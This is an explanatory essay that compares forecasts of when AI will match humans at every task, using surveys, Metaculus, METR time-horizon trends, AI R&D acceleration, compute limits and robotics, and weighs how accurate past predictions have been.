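Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter and revise forecasts. Grace and colleagues report that its median date for AGI was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025. On 26 July 2026, Metaculus's own list of AGI questions showed October 2032 for the "first general AI system", based on about 1,900 forecasters. If all three dates are for the same question, the forecast moved eight years earlier between 2023 and 2025 and has since moved about a year later.

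On the same list, the date for "weakly general AI" was August 2028, based on about 1,800 forecasters. Both questions depend on a short set of tests. The harder one requires a single system to pass a long Turing test and assemble a model car with a robot's hands, among other things. A system could pass all the tests and still be unable to do many ordinary jobs, so it is not surprising that the dates are earlier than those for HLMI.

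The main forecasts compare as follows:

| Term | What has to happen | Who answered | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | AI researchers, December 2024 | 2042 |
| Full automation of labour | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | AI researchers, December 2024 | 2098 |
| AGI | Most panelists agree that a system on sale beats strong professionals at 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at up to five times the cost | Expert panel, April to May 2026 | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
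| AGI | The same | Superforecasters, April to May 2026 | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| First general AI system | One system passes a fixed list of tests, including a physical one | Metaculus users, July 2026 | October 2032 |
| Weakly general AI | One system passes an easier list of tests | Metaculus users, July 2026 | August 2028 |

The expert panel's AGI should in most respects be easier to reach than HLMI, because it leaves out physical work, exempts a tenth of the tasks in each occupation and allows a machine to cost more than a person. It is harder in that the system must be on sale and must beat better-than-average workers. Yet the panel's date is later than the researchers' date for HLMI, so the dates evidently depend on who answered as well as on the definition.

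### Why "every" makes the date later

Machines will match humans at every task only when they can do the last remaining task as well as humans can. A forecaster can therefore be confident about each task separately and still expect the whole set to take much longer.

Suppose there are ten tasks, and machines have a 90% chance of mastering each of them by some year. If the chances are independent, meaning that success at one task makes success at another no more likely, the chance of mastering all ten is

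0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

If machines have a 90% chance of mastering each of ten tasks, and those chances are independent, they have about a one in three chance of mastering all ten. For a hundred such tasks, the chance is less than one in 30,000. Machines would need a 99.3% chance at each task to have even odds of mastering all hundred.

Real tasks are not independent. A model that becomes better at reading contracts will probably become better at reading medical notes too. In the extreme case, all ten tasks would depend on the same discovery, and the chance of mastering them all would be 90%. The real chance is probably between that and the figure for independent tasks, since progress in language is of limited help to a robot that has to feed cable through the wall of an old house.

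This may be another reason for the gap between HLMI and full automation. People who imagine one general machine treat the tasks as closely linked, while people who have just gone through a list of occupations are more likely to see separate obstacles.

The researchers' answers about particular tasks fit this pattern. In 2023, they gave 33 of 39 tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. The tasks they expected to take longer included installing the wiring in a house and solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics. Machines that could do the other 38 tasks but not the wiring would not yet qualify as HLMI.

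The institute's panel also expects a long wait between impressive performance and AGI. The median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 a model will succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The panel's median date for AGI is twenty years later.

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, studied more than 6,000 text-based work tasks, using over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the spring of 2024 and more than 70% of the time by the autumn of 2025. If the trend continues, the researchers expect success rates of 88% to 97% on most such tasks by 2030. This forecast is for most text-based tasks and for work that is just good enough to use, whereas HLMI requires machines to do better than people at all tasks,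 including those that can't be done at a keyboard.

The difference between "most" and "every" also affects the argument from the soul, because its defender needs only one task at which machines don't match humans. If the panel agreed in 2050 that AGI had arrived, people could still be better at up to a tenth of the non-physical tasks in every office job, and at all physical work. The defender could say that one of those tasks requires a soul. HLMI would leave no such tasks, except those that count only if a human does them.

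### What the forecasts leave out

The HLMI dates assume no major negative disruption to science, which presumably rules out a world war, a catastrophic pandemic or an economic collapse. Anyone who thinks such events are fairly likely should expect HLMI later than the survey's date. It is less clear whether the assumption also rules out a decision to slow AI down. Nearly 40% of the researchers in the Cybernews poll wanted development of the most advanced systems to slow, according to Playtech, so such a decision is not a remote possibility. The panel's AGI question, as the Forecasting Research Institute published it, contains no such assumption, so panelists should have allowed for wars and slowdowns in their answers.

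The forecasts are also a poor guide to how many experts think machines will *never* match humans. Grace and colleagues fitted gamma distributions, which always approach 100% eventually, so they can represent "never" only as a very distant date. The 20% chance that the panel will not agree on AGI before 2100 covers several outcomes, including AGI arriving in 2120, the panel remaining undecided, and AGI being impossible.

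In the Cybernews poll, only 3.9% of the researchers, or about four people, said that AGI cannot be achieved. More than half (52.4%) thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough, which is a claim about difficulty rather than a limit in principle. The 3.9% figure is weak evidence against the argument from the soul, because people who believe that machines can't think may be less likely to choose a career in AI, and AI researchers have no special knowledge of whether humans have souls.

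## How accurate have such forecasts been?

No machine matches humans at every task, so no forecast of the date can have come true yet. But some forecasts gave dates that have passed, and machines have since mastered some of the individual tasks that experts made predictions about.

### Turing, Simon and Minsky

In 1950, Turing predicted that in about fifty years, computers with about 10⁹ bits of storage would play the imitation game well. He thought an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly telling the computer from the human after five minutes of questions.

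Turing was about right on storage. His figure of 10⁹ bits is 125 megabytes, roughly the working memory of a good home computer in 2000. He was wrong about conversation, because judges in the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for chatbots, still had little trouble spotting the programs that year. In 2014, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy convinced a third of the judges at an event in London that it was human, though critics objected that this persona excused its mistakes. Language models did much better in 2025, so Turing's date was between 14 and 25 years too early, depending on whether the 2014 result counts.

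Turing's prediction was also modest. In a 1952 radio discussion, he said it would be at least 100 years before a machine stood any chance of passing his test with no questions barred.

In 1965 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, made a bolder forecast, writing that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. This is close to the definition of HLMI, without the condition on cost. By 1985, a program at the Digital Equipment Corporation worked out which parts to include in customers' computer orders, and the best chess machines played at master level, but no machine could clean a hotel room or follow an ordinary conversation.

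In 1967, Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. "Substantially" and "generation" are vague, but it is hard to find a reading on which this had happened by the late 1990s.

Until machines match humans at every task, a forecast of when they will can be proven wrong only if its date was too early. If someone in 1965 had predicted 2200, that forecast might turn out to be further off than Simon's, but nobody could show it yet. Any list of failed forecasts will therefore contain only early ones, so it can't show that experts are always too optimistic.

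The forecasters people still quote may also be unusual. When Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists in the early 1970s, most apparently did not expect human-level AI by 2014, and they were right.

### Do predictions cluster 15 to 25 years ahead?

Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012) analysed 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, for example by taking the midpoint of a range.

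Armstrong and Sotala reported that 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. They concluded that the experts' predictions were no better than the non-experts'. They also rejected the popular idea that people predict AI will arrive just before they die, because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's life expectancy.

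There are theoretical reasons to expect poor forecasts of human-level AI. Experts tend to forecast well when they soon find out whether they were right, and people who forecast human-level AI almost never do. Timing is also harder to predict when the remaining work needs new ideas than when it mostly needs effort. Engineers can often estimate how long a large project will take, but mathematicians seldom try to say when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis.

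The comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a spreadsheet error. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the data never recorded who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala seem to have used a column that recorded *how* each person reached a prediction, with "expert authority" as one possible answer. Ray Kurzweil and four others therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agree that this was a mistake.

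Armstrong then recounted the predictions by the type of person who made them:

| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

People who had chosen to work on AGI now appear to have expected it much sooner than other AI researchers did, though Armstrong calls the data "incredibly sparse". This could be because they knew more or because optimists are more likely to choose that work. The figures don't show which group was more accurate.

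Armstrong still finds some clustering, though it is weaker, with every group except "others" favouring dates 10 to 25 years ahead. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* finds that old and new predictions have similar distributions, leaving aside the very oldest. This is weak evidence that forecasters were not responding much to what they learned. If people always said "twenty years", the predicted date would move a year later every year. In recent surveys of AI researchers, the predicted date for HLMI has instead moved earlier.

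### Single tasks in the expert surveys

AI Impacts' surveys also asked when AI would be able to do particular tasks. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared the median answers from 2016 and 2022 with what machines had done by 2023. These are some of his results:

| Task | 2016 median | 2022 median | First done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
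| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answer questions that have no settled answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best players of Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry | 2021 or 2022 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
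| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | Not by 2023 |

The 2016 forecasts look good. Alexander counts six tasks that machines achieved before the median forecast date and six that they achieved later or that are overdue, though his table seems to contain seven or eight in the second group.

These judgements are partly subjective. Levermore (2023) graded the same 32 tasks in February 2023 and did not count the history essay as done. The result also depends on how the forecasts are summarised. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gives 2026 for essays, but the experts' median answer was 2023, so their forecast was either three years too late or exactly right.

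Levermore estimated that the 2016 experts expected about nine of the 32 tasks to be done by then, and he judged that ten were. He also calculated their Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't). The experts scored 0.21, where 0 is perfect and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Their score would have been worse if all their dates had been 1.5 times nearer or further away.

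Someone who gave every task a 31% chance, matching the ten of 32 that machines mastered, would also have scored about 0.21 (0.31 × 0.69). So the experts were good at predicting how many tasks machines would master, but not clearly good at predicting which ones. Levermore is more positive because the score worsened to 0.31 when he shuffled the dates among the tasks, but he tried only one shuffle. His method also rounded the experts' probabilities, which probably made their score worse.

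### What went wrong in 2022

The 2022 forecasts look much worse. By Alexander's count, machines had done nine of the tasks by 2023, all earlier than the experts had expected. The experts had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of being done so soon.

He found nine forecasts that were too late and none that were too early, partly because of when he counted. Every median date in the 2022 survey was 2024 or later, so no forecast could have proved too early by 2023. The experts' errors about what machines could already do are harder to excuse. In 2022 they expected a program to beat top poker players in 2027, but one had done so in 2019. Some may have assumed that a survey would not ask about something machines could already do. That would not explain their forecasts for five new tasks, which they expected to take between four and ten years and which ChatGPT did about three months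 after the survey closed.

Alexander suggests that people forecast whatever number of years away sounds right for a task of a given difficulty, regardless of the year in which they are asked. Between 2016 and 2022, the date experts forecast for the typical task moved three years later. It would not have moved if they had kept their original dates, and would have moved six years if they had simply repeated the same number of years away. If Alexander is right, the 2016 experts were partly lucky, because progress happened to match the numbers that sounded reasonable.

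When Grace and colleagues repeated the questions in 2023, researchers expected only a few tasks to be more than ten years away for machines, including proving publishable theorems and solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics without human help.

The experts now seem to have been most wrong about mathematics. In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, on which the best human entrant scored 90. If that is accurate, the 2016 forecast was about 26 years too late, while the 2022 forecast was close. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem. If the proof is correct and the model had no human help, which two mathematicians dispute, the 2023 forecast for open problems was at least seven years too late. The theorem task is harder to grade because the machine must also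 come up with the theorems and do so routinely.

### Sceptics and chess

People who doubted AI have made failed predictions too, though the best-known example is usually described slightly inaccurately. In 1958, Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus replied in a 1965 RAND Corporation report that chess programs were still poor and that a ten-year-old beginner had beaten one. In 1967, Dreyfus lost to a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

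His opponents treated this as a refutation, but Dreyfus said he had only described the programs of the time and had never claimed that computers could not play chess. He did argue more generally that good players "zero in" on promising moves, whereas programs count through the alternatives, and that counting would soon become hopeless because there are so many. That prediction was wrong for chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by examining about 200 million positions a second.

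Douglas Hofstadter made a clearer mistake in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence and might prefer to talk about poetry, but Deep Blue could only play chess.

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong describes a later paper in which he, Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh used Dreyfus's criticism as one of five case studies. They found that experts were generally overconfident and that explicit models did better than expert judgement.

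### AI 2027 and other recent forecasts

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over coding and then AI research, and becomes far more capable than people by the end of 2027. Lifland says in an AXRP interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began writing.

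The team assessed its own predictions for 2025 in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026):

| Measure | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| An AI company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
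| Top US company's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The team estimated that overall progress on the numerical predictions was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. Weighting all 15 predictions equally gives 75%, but seven concerned computing power, so the team averaged by category instead. Progress on the length of coding task that AI can complete was 4% faster than the team's original model predicted, but a third slower than predicted by the graph it published, which contained an error.

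At 65% of the predicted speed, the scenario's events for 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, because they would start about 32 months after publication instead of 21 and end after about 50 months instead of 33. The team prefers a range of mid-2028 to mid-2030 because it expects growth in computing power and staff to slow.

The team found most of its qualitative predictions to be on pace, but that is weaker evidence because the authors graded themselves and admit that some of the statements were already true when they published them. Still, few forecasters publish predictions specific enough to grade. One of the graders later wrote in a comment on Second Thoughts that revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario.

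Kokotajlo was already well regarded for his 2021 forecast of the next five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises it highly but lists some misses. The United States restricted chip exports about a year and a half earlier than he predicted, AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy about three years earlier, and the rise in AI propaganda he expected did not happen. His success is some evidence of skill, but when many people make forecasts, a few will do well by luck, and those are the ones readers hear about.

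Other forecasts for 2025 also erred in both directions. Respondents to a survey on AI progress that year expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by December, but it reached 81%. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, forecasts were too high overall, and people who expected HLMI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later.

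Bolder claims did worse. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions* grades as "mostly false". Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, and none did. The announced solution to Navier-Stokes, one of those problems, came less than a year later from a different model. If the solution stands, this forecaster was much closer than the researchers who had expected such a result to take more than a decade.

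Even forecasters whose accuracy has been measured seem to find AI hard to predict. Alexander reports an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, including 56 about AI. The site's forecasts beat a formula based on how often similar things had happened, but the advantage on AI questions was only about 70% as large as on all questions. The AI questions may just have been harder.

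### How to adjust the HLMI dates

Experts have forecast dates that were too late for many tasks, mostly in language, code and mathematics. Levermore found that AI had progressed faster than the 2016 experts expected in text and coding, and more slowly in game playing and robotics. Subtracting a few years to correct for this would be reasonable for a forecast about office work, but less so for the survey's HLMI date, which depends on progress in the slowest areas. Unexpectedly fast progress in mathematics would bring HLMI much closer only if it also led to better robots.

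Adding decades because Simon and Minsky were wrong is no better supported. They made their forecasts when computers were millions of times less powerful than today's, and their failure is weak evidence about forecasts by people who have seen what language models can do. Levermore also found no evidence either way on whether people who forecast well over a few years forecast well over many. Armstrong and Sotala advised being much less certain about any date, and that still seems right. A person who starts from the survey's date of 2042 should take both 2030 and 2080 seriously.

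The missed deadlines are also poor evidence that machines are limited in principle. Simon and Newell predicted that a machine would be world chess champion by 1968. No machine was close by then, but one beat the world champion 29 years later.

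## Why do forecasters disagree by decades?

In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. (Eli Lifland is one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*.) Six months earlier, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel had expected AGI in 2050, if it comes this century.

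The forecasters disagree about whether recent trends will last, how much AI can speed up its own development, and whether shortages or political decisions will hold back progress. Anyone forecasting "every task" also has to predict what robots will be able to do. The two milestones differ, but too little to explain a gap of more than twenty years. The soul doesn't explain the gap either, since neither forecast assumes anything about souls.

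### Time horizons

The trend that forecasters argue about most comes from METR, a research group in Berkeley that tests AI systems. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and records how long they take. It has more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
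2. The model attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a task takes a person.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve passes through 50%.

A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours. When models succeed, they are usually several times faster than people.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (released March 2023), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025), and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours because the newest models fail very few of them.

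Estimates of the doubling time vary. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. With a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days since 2019, though it later corrected a mistake that affected its measurements. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project used 4 to 4.5 months in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

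A working year is about 2,000 hours, or about seven doublings from 16 hours, since 16 × 2⁷ = 2,048. Seven doublings would take 1.7 years at 89 days per doubling, 2.3 years at four months and 3.8 years at 196 days. Counting from May 2026, models would complete half of all year-long software tasks between early 2028 and early 2030.

Someone who expects machines to need decades must therefore argue that the trend will slow greatly or that it measures the wrong thing. Seven doublings would take 20 years only if each took almost three years.

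### Reliability

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that the 50% horizon doesn't measure reliable performance. He considers unreliability the main problem with present AI. A 50% success rate would be too low for work such as accounting.

Horizons are much shorter at higher success rates. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute gives Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes.

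METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks. But extending the curve through Mythos Preview's 50% and 80% horizons gives roughly four minutes. The table shows how long it would take to reach 2,000 hours from each starting point.

| Success rate | Horizon, May 2026 | Doublings needed | At 89 days each | At 4 months each | At 196 days each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
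| 50% | 16 hours | 7.0 | 1.7 years | 2.3 years | 3.8 years |
| 80% | 3.1 hours | 9.3 | 2.3 years | 3.1 years | 5.0 years |
| 99% | about 4 minutes | 14.8 | 3.6 years | 4.9 years | 7.9 years |

So if the trend holds at every success rate, even a strict standard of reliability adds only a few years.

The institute's experts evidently don't expect it to hold. Their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours is 2030, and the superforecasters' is 2028. But going from 3.1 hours to eight takes only 1.4 doublings, or less than a year at any of the rates in the table. The best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, so many of the experts may have answered before they saw the Mythos result. They expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR published a figure close to that before the survey closed.

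### Benchmark tasks and real work

Another critic, Witkin, argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people. METR itself thinks its times are probably too long, because the people it hired knew less about each task than someone who does similar work every day.

Errors of this kind have a fairly small effect on forecasts. If every human time were ten times too long, correcting it would remove 3.3 doublings, which models would regain in ten months to two years. The doubling time would be wrong only if the error differed between long and short tasks.

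A more serious objection is that METR's tasks are unlike most work. Each has clear instructions and a result that a computer can score. Witkin points out that none involves dealing with other agents, and that mistakes seldom have serious consequences. METR agrees that AI with an eight-hour horizon could not automate all jobs. It has found that AI agents (models that can act on a computer) do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic check scores it.

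Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure this gap with data from inside two AI companies. After adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools, he finds that agents succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks of only about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates from benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times as long. Naam concedes that even a hundredfold gap is only seven doublings, so his case for slower progress depends on his finding that the horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October.

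OpenAI's figures look different at lower success rates. *Research acceleration* reports that in March 2026, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 23% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By October, they completed 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. Because they did better on tasks twice as long, the length of task they could complete at about this success rate more than doubled in seven months. That is broadly consistent with METR's trend, unless researchers had started to choose tasks that suited the agents.

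Naam could be right about the 80% horizon as well. Agents may be getting much better at long tasks, which they still usually fail, while making nearly as many mistakes on short ones as before. In that case, AI would soon be very useful for work that someone can check and repeat, but would take much longer to replace people in jobs where mistakes are expensive.

### Does AI speed up AI research?

Progress could also go faster than the trend. AI companies now use their models to write code, run experiments and find faults. If better models speed up research, each improvement could help bring about the next.

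Whether this process sustains itself depends on how quickly the remaining problems get harder. Suppose the first improvement takes 12 months and each improvement doubles the speed of research. If each also needs 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the second takes 9 months and the third 6.75, and any number of improvements would fit into four years unless something else slowed research. If each needs 2.5 times as much work, the second takes 15 months and the third almost 19, so progress slows down even though AI is helping.

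The best outside evidence on how much AI is helping AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. They measured progress with the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. By this measure, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

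Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics also doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR itself cautions that the index may exaggerate the real improvement, because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, staff estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, which METR regards as very weak evidence.

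Lifland and colleagues changed their forecasts mainly because of METR's report. They interpret it as showing that AI has raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its earlier level, which is about right if the overall pace is 1.9 times its earlier level and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this happening by November was below 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model.

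They all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They define this roughly as AI so good that a company would rather have it alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Lifland's median had been about 2030. Mowshowitz himself puts the chance for 2027 somewhat below 50%.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods and got dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because some of the methods start from the same METR estimate and others rely on Anthropic's own figures. METR also said it would not be surprised if the true pace were only 1.3 times the earlier one. If AI accounted for 80% of that increase, it would have raised the pace to 1.24 times the earlier one. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI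 safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a figure between 1.15 and 1.3 for this year. So at the low end of METR's range, the result would give little reason to change one's mind.

There is also evidence that people are still essential to the research. OpenAI's agents succeeded by themselves in 79% of attempts to monitor training runs, but in only 25% of attempts to write code for the systems that run finished models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that researchers rarely used agents for high-level planning. The tasks that AI can't do could limit how much research speeds up. If they take up 20% of researchers' time, research can become at most five times as fast, even if AI does the other 80% instantly.

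METR's own test of cost supports the same conclusion. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that six models tried to speed up a small language model's training, which volunteers had already made 33 times faster. Each further 1% gain in speed had cost about $2,500 in human work. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. METR estimated that people become better value than the models above a budget of between $0 and $3,300, depending on the model. These models are weaker than Anthropic's unreleased ones, and the estimate of human costs is very uncertain.

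Naam adds that economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the recent acceleration to increased spending and other inputs. This doesn't directly contradict METR. METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute, and money also pays for staff, data and experiments. But if extra money caused much of the acceleration, companies would have to keep increasing their spending to maintain it.

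### Compute, power and money

So far, companies have been able to afford more and more computing power. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eight times early in 2026. Growth like this can't go on for long. If combined revenue of $100 billion grew eightfold every year, it would reach $51 trillion after three years, more than 40% of what the world now produces in a year.

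Electricity sets a limit too. The 100,000 H100 chips in the xAI data centre mentioned earlier use up to 70 megawatts. A thousand times as many would need 70 gigawatts, more than Britain uses on a winter evening. Newer chips do more calculations per watt, so a thousandfold increase in compute would take less power than this. But companies would still have to build power stations and transmission lines, which often takes years.

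A less obvious limit concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. *METR Time Horizons* argues that horizons have grown unusually fast because companies were expanding this kind of training from a very small base. If it takes up 1% of a company's compute, doing ten times as much raises total compute use by only 9%. Once it takes up half, doing ten times as much multiplies total use by 5.5. The article therefore predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027.

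The philosopher Toby Ord, who has written a series of essays on AI and compute, also expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027. He argues that recent gains have relied heavily on reinforcement learning and on letting models compute for longer before they answer. Both methods need little compute at first, but expanding them further takes a great deal more.

This seems a good reason to doubt that horizons will keep doubling every 89 days, but it gives little reason to expect decades of delay. If the doubling time returned to seven months, the seven doublings from 16 hours to a working year would take about four years. *METR Time Horizons* predicts a slowdown and still gives a median of three years for AGI.

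METR saw no evidence at Anthropic of a shortage of compute, data or new ideas that would stop progress in the next 12 months. However, it changed its mind about such limits several times during the study and is not confident in its conclusion. A shortage that begins in 2029 would also fit everything METR saw.

### Are language models the wrong method?

If present methods can't reach human level, more compute won't help. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, does not consider large language models a viable path to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). He thinks people learn most of what they know about the world by watching it and acting in it, and that a machine needs an internal model of the world that lets it predict the results of its actions.

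LeCun has also argued that a language model's mistakes accumulate, because the model produces text one piece at a time and each piece depends on the earlier ones. If a model has a 99.9% chance of getting each step right and can't recover from a mistake, its chance of finishing 1,000 steps correctly is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 5,000 steps, it is less than 1%.

The calculation is correct, but it assumes that the model never corrects itself. A model that writes a program can run it, see that it fails and try again. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in horizons partly to models getting better at adapting to their mistakes. LeCun's argument is stronger for tasks where the model gets no sign that it has made a mistake, or can't undo one.

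It is hard to say what would refute LeCun's view of language models, because the term is no longer precise. Most leading models also learn from images, and Marcus thinks much of their recent progress comes from conventional software connected to them, such as programs that run and check code. If such a system matched people at everything, LeCun could say it was more than a language model.

He would be clearly wrong if a system built around a model trained mainly to predict text could learn an unfamiliar physical job about as quickly as a human apprentice, whatever tools the system used. His view would gain support if compute rose for several years with little improvement, or if a different kind of system overtook language models at lower cost.

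Even if LeCun is right, machines may not need decades to match humans. In 2024 he said it would take years, if not a decade, to get his own approach to work. Researchers might find a better method sooner, or not for fifty years, so a forecaster who agrees with him should predict a later date and be less certain about it.

### Physical work

Lifland and colleagues' forecasts for 2027 and 2028 concern research and office work. The survey's date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) also depends on machines being able to do physical work, such as wiring a house or helping a patient out of bed.

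METR's follow-up study, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), included self-driving cars and several kinds of computer work. It found similar exponential trends outside software but very different starting points, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If robots' horizons are a thousandth as long as software's, they need about ten doublings to reach software's current level. That would take a little over three years if horizons double every four months, or almost 17 years if they double every 20 months.

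Robots do well at some physical tasks. By September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The company calculates that they had about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had in the same places. But Waymo took more than 15 years to get this far with a single occupation, and its cars still drove only in certain cities.

Machines are much further behind at housework. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, simulated robots attempted 50 household tasks, such as tidying and cooking. The winning team scored 26%, including credit for partly finished tasks. That result is a year old, and the field may have advanced quickly since, but a simulated kitchen is also easier than a real one in some ways, since nothing in it breaks permanently.

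A forecaster who expects superhuman AI researchers soon can argue that these researchers would also design better robots. They probably would, but the robots would still have to practise. If learning a job took a million attempts of ten minutes each, one robot would need 19 years and a thousand robots would need a week. The time needed therefore depends largely on how many robots companies can afford to build and how much of the practice can be done in simulation.

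This is probably the best reason to expect that machines will take a long time to match humans at every task. A person could accept METR's trend for software and still expect electricians to outperform machines in 2045.

### Pauses and regulation

Governments or companies could also decide to slow AI down. Lifland and colleagues want a substantial deliberate slowdown, but their forecast for 2027 assumes there won't be one. The expert panel's forecast for AGI doesn't make that assumption.

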